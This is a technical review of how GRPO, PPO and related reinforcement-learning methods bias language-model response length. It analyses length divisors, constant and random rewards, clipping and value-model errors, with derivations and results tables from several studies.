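Schwab shows that a biased update need not lower the expected reward, and works out when it does. If all correct responses have one length and all wrong ones another, dividing by length still raises the expected reward for small enough steps, however the policy is parameterized. Harm requires variation within the correct or the wrong responses. (For a single prompt, this also counts in favour of balanced averaging, which gives every correct response one weight and every wrong response another.)

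Schwab's counterexample has three possible responses.

| Response | Probability | Length | Effect of the update on its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.1 | 100 | rises |
| Correct, short | 0.1 | 1 | rises |
| Correct, long | 0.8 | 100 | falls |

The policy has an adjustable score for each response, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Dividing by length gives the short correct response a hundred times the weight of the long correct one. The update raises the short response's score and lowers the long one's, and some of the probability that the long response loses goes to the wrong response. A correct response becomes less likely overall, even though the rewards were correct. This happens only if the other responses are more than about 33 times as long as the short one.

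The idealized update used in these calculations would not show this failure, because it changes each response's probability directly. Schwab proves that with this full control and rewards of 0 and 1, dividing by length cannot lower the expected reward to first order. Real networks lie between the two cases. In a further simulation, reward with the length divisor fell at first, then recovered and rose above the reward without it. So even a bias demonstrated at one point in training doesn't determine which rule ends up better.

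### Comparing segments of equal length

In *Rethinking the Comparison Unit in Sequence-Level Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare only pieces of text of equal length, which would remove the conflict between the two definitions. Their method, EqLen, generates two responses to a question in parallel. When one ends, say after 300 tokens, it is paired with the first 300 tokens of the other. The unfinished response then becomes the shared beginning of two new continuations, which again run until one ends. Training ignores the shared beginning and compares only the new text, so both members of a pair always have the same length and a length divisor can't favour either.

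Ding and colleagues motivate this by arguing that dividing by length favours short responses, while not dividing favours long ones because their gradients add up to more. The second claim is overstated, because the exact gradient requires the longer sum, which pushes a long wrong response down as much as it pushes a long correct one up.

Researchers compared EqLen with five other methods, using the same amount of compute for each and five random seeds. The table shows Qwen3-32B's accuracy on two mathematics competitions.

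| | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.9% | 51.5% |
| GRPO | 75.8% | 54.6% |
| GSPO | 76.6% | 55.4% |
| Dr. GRPO | 77.4% | 56.1% |
| DAPO | 78.2% | 57.8% |
| LUSPO | 78.8% | 58.2% |
| EqLen | 84.2% | 64.0% |

The three methods without a per-response divisor scored higher than the two with one, here and in all the paper's other comparisons. But neighbouring methods often differ by less than their margins of error, and Huang and colleagues' results for Qwen3-1.7B don't show the same advantage.

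EqLen's lead is much larger, but most of it probably doesn't come from equal lengths. Ding and colleagues tested a variant that stops after the first pair, keeping the equal-length comparison but dropping the continuations. It scored 77.5% on AIME 2025, about the same as Dr. GRPO. The full method also gets about six times as many training samples from the same computing time, and it scores intermediate pieces of a solution separately, which gives the policy more detailed feedback than a single reward at the end.

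EqLen's reward may even add a new pressure towards longer responses. The finished member of a pair gets the reward for its own answer, but the unfinished member gets the best reward among all its continuations. Suppose each complete answer has a 50% chance of being right and the unfinished response has two independent continuations. The unfinished member then gets a reward of 1 in 75% of cases, and the finished one in 50%. EqLen skips pairs with equal rewards. In the remaining pairs, the finished response loses three times as often as it wins (37.5% of all pairs against 12.5%), and each loss makes the model less likely to stop at that point.

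Averaging the continuations' rewards instead of taking the best would remove this imbalance, since each side would then win equally often. When Ding and colleagues tried averaging, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 84.2% to 80.6%. They attribute the drop to wrong continuations reducing the credit given to a good beginning. They compare the variants by accuracy, so the results don't show whether taking the best reward also made responses longer.

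## Constant rewards under GRPO and PPO

If every response earns the same reward, the reward can't favour long responses or short ones, so any change in length must come from the optimizer or the rest of the training setup. What this control tests depends on the optimizer. GRPO gets no learning signal from a constant reward, while PPO can keep changing the policy until its value model has learned the constant.

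### Zero advantages under GRPO

When every response in a group gets the same reward $c$, the rewards have mean $c$ and standard deviation 0. GRPO's formula gives 0/0, but programs usually add a small number to the denominator, so every advantage is 0. Every clipped token term is therefore also 0, whatever the probability ratio. Unless the loss has other terms, the gradient is zero and the policy doesn't change.

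Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, confirmed this while studying random rewards for Qwen2.5-Math models. They gave each response a reward of 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise. When they set the probability to 0, every response earned 0 and training did not change the model.

The value of a constant reward makes no difference under GRPO, because GRPO subtracts the mean reward of each group of responses. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) includes runs with an inverted reward, which gives 1 to wrong answers and 0 to correct ones. On a question that the policy never solves, the ordinary reward is always 0 and the inverted reward is always 1, so neither provides a training signal under GRPO.

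A constant-reward run under GRPO is a good test for bugs and for other active terms in the loss. If length drifts, the cause might be a bug or an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more tokens. The run can't test length normalization, because the factor $1/|o_i|$ multiplies an advantage of zero. GRPO and Dr. GRPO would both leave length unchanged, so the run can't show how they differ when advantages are not zero.

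The KL penalty stays in the loss when the advantages vanish, but GRPO's usual estimate of it has zero gradient as long as the policy equals the reference policy. If the starting model is the reference, the penalty can't make the policy start to drift. It has an effect when rewards become constant later in training, because by then the policy has moved and the penalty pulls it back toward the reference.

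*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi et al., April 2025) has an example of each situation. In one run, GRPO trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on eight MATH problems. Once the model solved all of them consistently, the policy loss fell to zero and progress stalled. The KL penalty could well have dominated at that point, as Fatemi and colleagues say.

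The other run used four olympiad problems that the model never solved. The reward and the policy loss stayed at zero, yet the model soon wrote fewer than 80 tokens per response. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that this happened because short responses incur a lower KL penalty. But a policy identical to its reference has no KL penalty at any length, so something else must have started the collapse. Adam may have started it, because it can turn rounding errors into steps of ordinary size when there is no real gradient. It is also unclear how many responses became short, because the caption to the plot gives only the minimum response length.

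### PPO's advantages before the value model has learned

PPO compares the reward with the value model's forecast, so a constant reward produces zero advantages only if the forecast is right. Suppose a response of $T$ tokens earns $R$ at its last token, and the value model predicts the same number $V$ at every token. With $\gamma = 1$ and no KL penalty, the forecast error is $R - V$ at the last token and 0 before it. Generalized advantage estimation carries this error backwards, shrinking it by a factor of $\lambda$ per token:

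$$\hat A_t = \lambda^{T-t}(R - V).$$

The average over the response is a geometric series divided by $T$:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat A_t = (R-V)\,\frac{1-\lambda^T}{T(1-\lambda)}.$$

For $\lambda = 0.95$ and $R - V = -1$, the average is about −0.20 at 100 tokens and −0.02 at 1,000. Only the last few dozen tokens receive much of the error, so a longer response averages nearly the same total over more tokens.

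Fatemi and colleagues base their explanation of length growth on this fact. They prove a similar formula for PPO, in which the average loss is proportional to the negative of the average advantage. When a wrong answer gets a negative reward, the loss is smaller for a long response than for a short one, and when the answer is correct, the loss is more negative for a short response. They conclude that PPO favours longer responses when answers are wrong and shorter ones when they are correct, and that the growth during training is a by-product of minimizing the loss.

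### A small loss is not a gradient towards length

How the loss varies with response length doesn't show whether PPO will make responses longer. PPO computes the loss after the responses are sampled and their advantages are fixed, so the optimizer can't lower the loss by lengthening a response. The update changes only the probabilities of the tokens in those responses, so its effect on length depends on which tokens become more or less likely.

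A toy policy makes this calculable. Let the policy end its response with probability $s$ at each token, so that training can change length only through $s$. Summing the token terms without a length divisor, the expected push on $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat A_t\,\frac{\partial \log \pi(o_t)}{\partial s}\right] = (R-V)\,\frac{1-\lambda}{s\,(1-\lambda+\lambda s)}.$$

If the reward is below the forecast, $s$ falls and responses get longer, and if it is above, they get shorter. So Fatemi and colleagues' conclusion can hold when $\lambda$ is below 1, but for a different reason than the one they give. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and $R - V = -1$, training discourages stopping more than continuing, because the token that ends a response gets an advantage of −1, while a token followed by twenty more gets only −0.36.

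The next table compares the size of the loss with the expected effect on length for the toy policy, again with $R - V = -1$. "Averaged" means the program divides each response's loss by its length.

| $\lambda$ | Token losses | Loss at 100 tokens | Loss at 1,000 tokens | Expected effect on length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | summed | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 1 | averaged | 1 | 1 | longer |
| 0.95 | summed | 19.9 | 20.0 | longer |
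| 0.95 | averaged | 0.20 | 0.02 | longer |

In the first row, long responses have ten times the loss of short ones, but nothing makes responses longer or shorter. In the second, the loss is the same at both lengths, but responses still get longer because of the length divisor. Long responses have a better loss than short ones only in the last row.

The result for $\lambda = 1$ with summed losses holds well beyond the toy policy. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, which introduced this estimator, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) show that $\lambda = 1$ adds no bias however poor the value model is, while $\lambda < 1$ adds bias only when the value model is inaccurate. They also show that $\lambda$ works like an extra discount on the forecast errors, so a negative error at the end counts for less the later it comes.

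Discounting a positive reward instead favors shorter responses. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2026) multiplied the reward for a correct answer by a factor slightly below 1 for each reasoning token. Under GRPO, responses became substantially shorter at about the same accuracy. Wrong answers earned 0, which discounting can't change. If they had earned −0.5, the same discount would have penalized long wrong answers less than short ones.

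Fatemi and colleagues' argument about GRPO has a similar gap. They prove that when a response has a negative advantage, lowering the probability of its final token reduces the loss, and they take this as sufficient to encourage longer responses. But lowering the probability of any earlier token also reduces the loss, and each of those tokens continued the response. Their explanation also gives a large role to unsolvable problems, for which the advantages are all zero under GRPO.

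### Training on problems the model rarely solves

Fatemi and colleagues tested their account with very small training sets. The PPO runs used $\lambda = 0.95$ and a limit of 20,000 tokens. A correct boxed answer received a reward of 1, a wrong boxed answer −0.5, and a response without a boxed answer −1.

The run closest to a constant-reward control trained the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it failed to solve even with extensive sampling. Fatemi and colleagues report that the reward was a constant −0.5. Responses grew longer as the policy loss fell, which they call direct evidence that minimizing the loss drives the growth.

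The correlation between loss and length is weak evidence for that, because the formula makes the loss fall whenever $T$ rises, whatever caused the rise. The loss would also fall if length stayed the same and the value model improved.

The theorem's prediction is also unreliable at these lengths because it can be off by up to $\epsilon/(1-\lambda)$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest change in the forecast from one token to the next. With a reward of −0.5, a forecast near 0 and 10,000 tokens, the predicted average loss is 0.001. A change in the forecast of 0.00005 per token could be enough to cancel that loss.

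A second set of runs used AIME 2024 problems that the model sometimes solved. The three training sets had four problems each, and the model's average success rates on them before training were 37.5%, 25% and 16%. Under both PPO and GRPO, accuracy rose and responses got shorter on all three sets.

These results fit the claim that correct answers shorten responses, but the harder sets don't fit a rule based on the sign of the reward. If every response had a boxed answer, the average reward would be $0.16 - 0.5 \times 0.84 = -0.26$ at a success rate of 16% and −0.13 at 25%. The value model starts near zero, so by that rule length should have risen at first on both sets. The published curves are averages over 50 steps, which could hide a brief rise. Shorter attempts may also have been correct more often, in which case the reward itself favoured them.

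For their practical method, Fatemi and colleagues trained with PPO on only eight difficult MATH problems and then tested the models more widely.

| | 1.5B model, tokens | 1.5B model, accuracy | 7B model, tokens | 7B model, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 4,842 → 1,965 | 84.2% → 81.0% | 3,718 → 2,041 | 92.9% → 90.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 12,104 → 6,752 | 32.5% → 30.0% | 10,510 → 6,632 | 53.3% → 51.7% |
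| AMC 2023 | 7,847 → 2,936 | 70.6% → 69.4% | 5,674 → 3,220 | 89.4% → 88.1% |
| MMLU, science subjects | 2,597 → 821 | 40.6% → 53.1% | 1,093 → 701 | 50.7% → 58.1% |

This is a large reduction for fewer than 60 training steps. However, accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points on every mathematics test, and the researchers chose checkpoints partly for short responses. The experiment shows that training on solvable problems can shorten responses, but not that PPO's treatment of positive rewards was the reason, because the reward on these problems varied between responses.

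Another run by Fatemi and colleagues casts some doubt on the constant-reward result. With $\lambda = 1$ and four olympiad problems, the reward stayed at −0.5 throughout, but the return, which is the value model's training target, grew exponentially from about step 100. This can't happen under the published formula, because the forecast errors cancel when $\lambda = 1$ and leave a target of exactly −0.5 at every token. Fatemi and colleagues attribute the growth to value differences between tokens, but those terms cancel. A KL penalty inside the token rewards, a forecast added at the token limit, or a bug could explain the growth. If the same factor was present in the $\lambda = 0.95$ run, it may be why that run's responses got longer.

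### How long the push should last

Once the value model predicts −0.5 everywhere, a reward of −0.5 produces zero advantages and no longer changes the policy under PPO. If responses get longer because the value model's predictions are wrong, the growth should therefore slow and stop, even if the policy never solves a problem.

Fatemi and colleagues argue that the forecast never quite catches up, because a penalty keeps the value model close to its previous version while the training target pulls it towards the reward. But the previous version moves too. If the penalty has weight $\kappa$ relative to the squared forecast error, each full update gives

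$$V_{n+1} = \frac{R + \kappa V_n}{1+\kappa},$$

so the gap shrinks by a factor of $\kappa/(1+\kappa)$ every time. With $\kappa = 9$, only 0.5% of it remains after 50 updates. The penalty delays learning without leaving a permanent gap.

Two features of real PPO programs could prolong the effect:

- The value model often learns from targets that also use $\lambda = 0.95$. If it had to learn each position separately and fitted its targets perfectly, the correction would travel back about $1/(1-\lambda) = 20$ tokens per round, or 500 rounds for a 10,000-token response. A real network shares parameters between positions and should learn a constant much faster.
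- Many programs standardize advantages across the batch. Dividing by their standard deviation makes a forecast error of 0.01 produce the same update as an error of 1, so the push may fade much later than the error does.

The clearest evidence that the value model can change response length comes from *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on a few dozen worked examples, then trained it with PPO on competition mathematics, using rewards of 1 and −1, no KL penalty and $\lambda = 0.95$. Following common practice, they initialized the value model from a reward model. Response length collapsed, and accuracy on AIME was 5.6%, compared with 35.8% for GRPO.

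They then froze the policy and trained the value model on its responses before starting PPO, and the collapse disappeared. Since the verifier scored only the final answer in both cases, the value model's starting point is a convincing cause of the collapse. Pretraining the value model raised AIME accuracy to 29.4%, and also using $\lambda = 1$ for its targets raised it to 41.9%.

By Fatemi and colleagues' rule, responses should have grown rather than shrunk, because most early answers to such hard problems were presumably wrong and earned −1. Yuan and colleagues point out that a reward model gives low scores to unfinished text, which makes the advantages of early tokens too high. That alone doesn't explain why responses got shorter, since long responses have early tokens too, but an invented example shows the missing step. Suppose every answer is wrong and the forecast rises steadily from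 −3 to −1 over 1,000 tokens, or 0.002 per token. Stopping at the start gives an advantage of $-1 - (-3) = +2$, while continuing to the end gives an early token at most $0.002/0.05 = 0.04$, so the policy learns to stop even though the reward is negative.

So the sign of $R - V$ matters, not the sign of the reward alone. Repeating the constant −0.5 run with a value model that already predicts −0.5 would separate the two accounts. If the wrong prediction caused the growth, the growth should vanish. In Yuan and colleagues' value pretraining, the loss fell quickly at first, as the predictions moved into the right range, and then more slowly. A constant reward needs only the first stage, so the pretraining would take little compute.

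### When cut-off responses get a different reward

A reward can be constant in the description of an experiment and still vary in the code. The usual culprit is the token limit. Suppose every response is meant to earn 1, but the program adds the reward at the end-of-sequence token. A response that reaches the limit has no such token and earns 0. The reward is then

$$R(o) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the response ends before the limit} \\ 0 & \text{if the limit cuts it off,} \end{cases}$$

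which is a reward for staying short. Some methods for shortening reasoning use the same rule on purpose, by paying for a correct answer only if it fits within a target length.

Even rare cut-offs matter under GRPO. In a group of sixteen with one cut-off response, the fifteen finished responses each get an advantage of +0.26 and the cut-off one gets −3.87. If 1% of responses reach the limit independently, about 15% of groups contain at least one. Length would then fall and level off once cut-offs became rare, and a reader who believed the reward was constant would blame the optimizer for the decline.

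With a negative constant, the same mistake rewards long responses. If finished responses get −0.5 and cut-off ones get 0, the policy receives more reward by never finishing. Fatemi and colleagues' scoring avoids this because a response that runs out of tokens before boxing an answer gets −1. Any cut-offs in their constant-reward run would have discouraged the growth in length they saw.

Ayoub and colleagues avoid the problem by defining their task so that responses that reach the limit go to the verifier like any others. A constant-reward run must also treat cut-off responses like the rest. This is easy to check, because the standard deviation of the rewards should then be exactly zero in every group.

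## Random rewards

GRPO learns nothing from a constant reward, but random rewards do change the policy. A program gives each response a 1 or a 0 at random, without looking at the text, so some responses in a group get positive advantages and others negative ones. Because the reward is unrelated to length or correctness, a consistent change in length can reveal a bias caused by the optimizer's clipping. This test doesn't reveal the bias caused by the length divisor, because the divisor's effects cancel on average when rewards are random.

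### The expected update

On the first update after sampling, clipping has no effect, and the averaging rules compared earlier all have the form

$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} w_i\,\hat A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q),$$

where $w_i$ is $1/|o_i|$ in GRPO, a constant in Dr. GRPO and $G/N$ with token averaging. Keep the $G$ responses fixed and draw the rewards. Every response has the same chance of a reward, so all of them have the same expected advantage. A group's advantages always sum to zero, so that expected advantage must be zero:

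$$\mathbb{E}\big[g \mid o_1,\dots,o_G\big] = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} w_i\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\hat A_i \mid o_1,\dots,o_G\big]}_{0}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q) = 0.$$

The weights depend only on the responses, so no choice of weights can change the result. In an appendix, Shao and colleagues derive the same thing for a loss with GRPO's length divisor. GRPO's opposite pressures on rewarded and unrewarded responses are still there, but with random rewards they cancel. (PPO needs an accurate value model for this result, as it does with constant rewards.)

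Even though the updates average to zero, each one moves the policy in a random direction, so average length still wanders within a single run. The length divisor affects how far it wanders. If lengths of 100 and 400 tokens are equally likely, the random change in average length per idealized update is about 1.6 times as large under GRPO as with a constant divisor of 250. Comparing the spread of lengths across many seeds could in principle detect the divisor's effect, but the learning rate and Adam also affect the spread.

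Random updates can raise average length even when they have no bias. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of stopping at each token, so its responses average 100 tokens. If training raises the log-odds of stopping by 0.2 in half the runs and lowers them by 0.2 in the other half, the two groups average 82 and 122 tokens, and the overall mean is 102. With shifts of 1.0, the overall mean would be 154. The average logarithm of length hardly changes in either case, so it is safer to compare across seeds.

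### What clipping adds

Once the policy has moved, clipping removes some tokens from the update, and which ones it removes depends on the sign of the advantage. Let $\mu$ be the average of the positive part of the advantage, which equals the average of the negative part. It is about 0.48 for groups of sixteen with even odds. Shao and colleagues show that the average coefficient on a token's gradient $\nabla_\theta \rho_t$ is then

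$$\begin{cases} +\mu & \text{if } \rho_t < 1-\epsilon \\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\epsilon < \rho_t < 1+\epsilon \\ -\mu & \text{if } \rho_t > 1+\epsilon. \end{cases}$$

If a token has become much less likely, clipping drops the updates that would lower its probability further and keeps those that would raise it. If the token has become much more likely, the reverse happens. Clipping therefore pulls tokens back towards their old probabilities, even though the rewards carry no information. The derivation assumes that a token's probability ratio is unrelated to its own reward. This is reasonable when training uses each response only once and keeps whole groups together, because the earlier updates then came from other prompts.

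Clipping affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token that starts at probability 0.85 would have to exceed 1.02 before clipping pushed it down, which is impossible. A token that starts at 0.02 only has to exceed 0.024. Shao and colleagues conclude that clipping strengthens whatever the policy already tends to do.

The theory predicts that this kind of clipping affects length but not in which direction, because the effect depends on how likely the policy already is to produce the token that ends the response. If the policy reliably stops after giving its answer, clipping should make it stop there even more reliably. If it tends to continue with a second solution or repeat itself, clipping could strengthen that tendency instead.

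In the proposed explanation for GSPO's length collapse, clipping drops more penalized responses than rewarded ones, so the length divisor's effects no longer cancel. The calculation behind that explanation assumed that correctness is unrelated to length, and random rewards make the assumption true. If the explanation is right, GSPO's responses should still get shorter under random rewards, while LUSPO's should not. This test would be easy to run because it needs no answer key.

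### Accuracy gains on MATH-500

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on a set of mathematics questions, using sixteen responses per question and no KL penalty or entropy bonus. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4% before training. It rose by 21.4 percentage points when each response had a 50% chance of being rewarded, regardless of its content. It rose by 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded, and by 24.1 points when the reward was for matching selected wrong answers.

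The gains depended heavily on the model. Under random rewards, Llama and OLMo models either did not improve or got worse, and the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took more than 100 steps to improve. Even for the 7B model, the gains from random and incorrect rewards mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release.

The probability of a reward had surprisingly little effect on the final result. Runs with probabilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.001 all eventually gained 15 to 20 points. At 0.001, only about 1.6% of groups contain any reward, or roughly one group in each batch of 64 questions. That group would typically have one large positive advantage and fifteen small negative ones. These advantages still average zero, but the actual steps may not, because Adam and caps on gradient size don't treat large and small gradients proportionally. A probability of 0.5 makes a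 cleaner control because the advantages are symmetric.

Shao and colleagues give code as an example of a habit that training strengthened. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python while solving a problem, although nothing runs the code. It wrote code in 65% of its MATH-500 responses before training and in up to 95.6% after training on random rewards. Before training, its accuracy was 60.9% with code and 28.0% without. If those accuracies had stayed the same, the shift towards code would have added about 10 points, roughly half the gain. This estimate is too high if the model tends to use code on easier questions. However, beginning each response with a sentence announcing a Python solution raised accuracy by 15 points without any training, so code probably helps this model.

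### Three ways to disable clipping

In the standard runs, each batch had 1,024 responses, which training split into eight updates of 128. Shao and colleagues disabled clipping in three ways:

- They removed the clipping term from the loss and kept the eight updates.
- They used all 1,024 responses in a single update, so every ratio was exactly 1.
- They sampled only 128 responses per batch, again for a single update.

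Random rewards improved accuracy consistently across seeds with clipping, but produced no meaningful improvement on average without it. Average token probability rose with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it, as expected from the paper's explanation.

None of the three comparisons changes only the clipping. The two single-update versions make an eighth as many updates per step, so 650 of their steps contain about as many updates as 81 steps of the standard run. This may be why they stayed near their starting accuracy. Removing the clipping term keeps the number of updates the same but also removes the limit on how far each token's probability can move. Those runs varied enormously between seeds, and some reached high accuracy by chance, so an average over a few of them is weak evidence of a modest drift in either direction.

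Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of their paper, from June 2025. They present clipping bias as the explanation in the abstract of the February 2026 revision.

### Whether the clipping effect is large enough

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with similar settings and reached the opposite conclusion. In their runs, accuracy sometimes declined with clipping and often improved without it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens.

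They also compare the size of the clipping effect with that of the ordinary update. For one response, let

$$N = \sum_t \rho_t \hat A, \qquad C = \sum_{t:\,\rho_t > 1+\epsilon} (1+\epsilon-\rho_t)\,\hat A.$$

$N$ is the objective without clipping, and $C$ is the correction made by the upper clipping limit. With Chen and colleagues' training settings, $\mathbb{E}|N|$ is at least 17 times $\mathbb{E}|C|$, and they conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal.

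The bound doesn't settle the question, because it compares sizes and ignores direction. Under random rewards, the ordinary contributions have random signs and largely cancel, while the clipping corrections might not, so the corrections could have a larger total effect even if each one is much smaller. Over $n$ responses, contributions of size 17 with random signs add up to about $17\sqrt n$, and constant contributions of size 1 add up to $n$. The totals are equal at 289 responses, or just over two updates. This calculation is crude, because real corrections won't all point the same way, the bound concerns the objective rather than its gradient, and the true ratio may be far above 17.

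The results on entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over possible responses, are more consistent. In Chen and colleagues' runs, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. This agrees fairly well with Shao and colleagues' finding about token probabilities. Both groups therefore have evidence that clipping makes a policy more confident under random rewards, but they disagree about whether that confidence improves accuracy. Chen and colleagues saw accuracy improve both when entropy fell and when it rose, which counts against a simple link between confidence and accuracy.

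Entropy can also drift without clipping. Random rewards should leave it unchanged to first order, but Chen and colleagues calculate the second-order effect. With two options, entropy falls on average if the more likely option has a probability below 0.824 and rises if the probability is above 0.824. A change in entropy without clipping therefore doesn't imply that the average update is nonzero, and the same caution applies to length.

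Their own explanation for the accuracy gains is that random rewards do less damage to strong models. In a group of $G$ responses with $n_c$ correct ones, they define damage as the total advantage that correct responses would have received from a true reward, minus what they receive from a random one. Its average is

$$\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}.$$

For a group of sixteen responses, this is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when fourteen are correct. It is also 1.75 when two are correct, so the formula doesn't separate strong models from weak ones. Before dividing by the standard deviation, this value equals the total advantage that a true reward would have given the correct responses. A random reward therefore gives correct responses no advantage on average, however strong the model is. The formula can explain why accuracy fluctuates less in a strong model, but not why accuracy improves.

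Random rewards also improved a model outside the Qwen2.5-Math family, a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In one run without clipping, it went from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before its gradients exploded around step 150. Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress when trained on harder competition problems instead.

### Benchmark contamination and weak baselines

A model may also improve on MATH-500 because it has already seen the questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* tests for this by showing models the first 60% of each question. From this part alone, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question exactly in 54.6% of cases and answered correctly in 53.6%. Llama-3.1-8B's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that model's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

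The same paper then reports training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model could not have memorized. Correct rewards improved performance steadily. Two runs with random rewards were unstable and brought no reliable improvement, but two runs are very few for such a noisy procedure. The correct reward also gave partial credit for answers close to the right number, so it was more detailed than the random reward, which was either 0 or 1.

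Contamination and clipping are compatible explanations. The paper uses Shao and colleagues' argument about likely tokens to explain how training brings out memorized answers. In this account, contamination determines what the model already tends to write, and clipping makes it write that more often. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches the model for layers that switch it from reasoning to memorized answers. But it assumes that every question the model answers correctly only after training was leaked, which is part of what is in dispute.

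Some of the gain may also come from a starting score that is too low. When Shao and colleagues replaced the standard prompt with Latin placeholder text, the untrained model's score on MATH-500 rose by 19.4 points to 68.8%, almost as large a gain as the one from random rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* finds that the official chat template lowers the base model's score, and that much of the apparent improvement only restores the score it had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue more generally that trained models should at least beat an untrained model with ordinary good prompting.

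Recovery from a bad prompt could also change response length, as in the Dr. GRPO comparison, so an experiment on length should start from a prompt that the model already handles well.

In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in verifiable rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) consider the cause of the gains an open question. They note that the competing studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

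### Two checkpoints trained on the same responses

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the effect of the starting model from that of the responses it generates. They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one after another five billion tokens of more specialized text. They had each checkpoint generate a fixed set of responses to synthetic arithmetic questions. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets with identical random rewards, using 16 runs of 500 updates for each combination.

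The last column of the table, calculated from the other columns, shows the average gain of the 15 runs left after excluding the best one.

| Responses from | Model trained | Starting accuracy | Best run | Mean gain (points) | Mean gain without best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 | 2.3 |
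| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 | 11.7 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that the starting model matters even when the responses and rewards are the same. The results on the later checkpoint's responses support this well. On the earlier checkpoint's responses, one run that reached 80% accounts for almost all of the difference. The other 15 runs gained about as little as the earlier model did.

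The gains can't come from memorized benchmark questions, because the questions were synthetic. They also can't come from a difference in how many correct responses happened to be rewarded, because both models trained on the same ones. This makes it hard for Chen and colleagues' explanation, which is based on a model's current accuracy, to account fully for the gains.

The results also depended on the prompt. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens and trained a later checkpoint on them with 32 seeds. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, the best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, every measurement stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction seems to have elicited a way of responding that training could strengthen, even without a problem to solve.

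In ordinary training, where each model generated its own responses, the results varied just as much. Eight runs from the later checkpoint gained 26.8 points on average, but only four reached high accuracy, between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve checkpoints from the same phase of training, the average gain ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. An experiment with one seed at one checkpoint could therefore have found a large gain, no effect or a large loss.

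### Evidence about response length

These experiments measure accuracy, and none of the four main papers plots response length in its main text, so their results don't show whether random rewards make responses longer or shorter. Shao and colleagues may already have the data. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post about their experiments, links to training logs on Weights & Biases, a service that records training runs. Such logs often include average response length.

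*Reasoning or Memorization?* gives indirect evidence of how much training on random rewards could have changed the length of answers. It compares the model's answers before and after training using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. On MATH-500, the score after training on random rewards was 0.601. The shared sequence can't be longer than the shorter text, so under the usual form of the score, two answers with this score can differ in length by a factor of at most 2.3. Typical answers therefore probably didn't become several times longer, though smaller changes, or extreme changes in a minority of answers, remain possible.

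The shift towards code could have changed average length by itself. Suppose responses with code average 500 tokens and those without average 800. When the share with code rises from 65% to 95.6%, the overall average falls from 605 tokens to 513, although neither kind has become shorter. In reality, responses with code could be the longer ones, in which case the shift would raise the average. Shao and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-Math models tend to repeat themselves and that responses with code often avoid this. Less repetition could also shorten responses, especially if some previously ran to the token limit.

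The nearest published evidence on length comes from rewards that are only partly random. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, discussed earlier, found similar declines in length with clean and noisy rewards. If a checker wrongly rewards a share $\rho^+$ of incorrect responses and wrongly rejects a share $\rho^-$ of correct ones, then, as Gupta and Joshi explain, the expected reward is

$$\rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*,$$

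where $r^*$ is the true reward. The group baseline removes the first term, so noise mainly weakens the signal. At 15% errors of each kind, 70% of it remains, and similar length curves are unsurprising. At 50%, nothing remains and the reward is random. Training at several error rates up to 50% would show how much of a change in length disappears along with the signal.

### What a change in length would mean

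If average length rose consistently across many seeds under random rewards, neither a reward that favours length nor higher rewards for longer reasoning could explain the rise. The length divisor would also be an unlikely cause on its own. Clipping would be the leading candidate, followed by an entropy bonus or the drift that random movement can produce. A run with one update per batch, continued until it has made as many updates as the clipped run, would help separate clipping from the other causes. Clipping would be the likely cause if the rise disappeared in that run, and would be ruled out if it remained.

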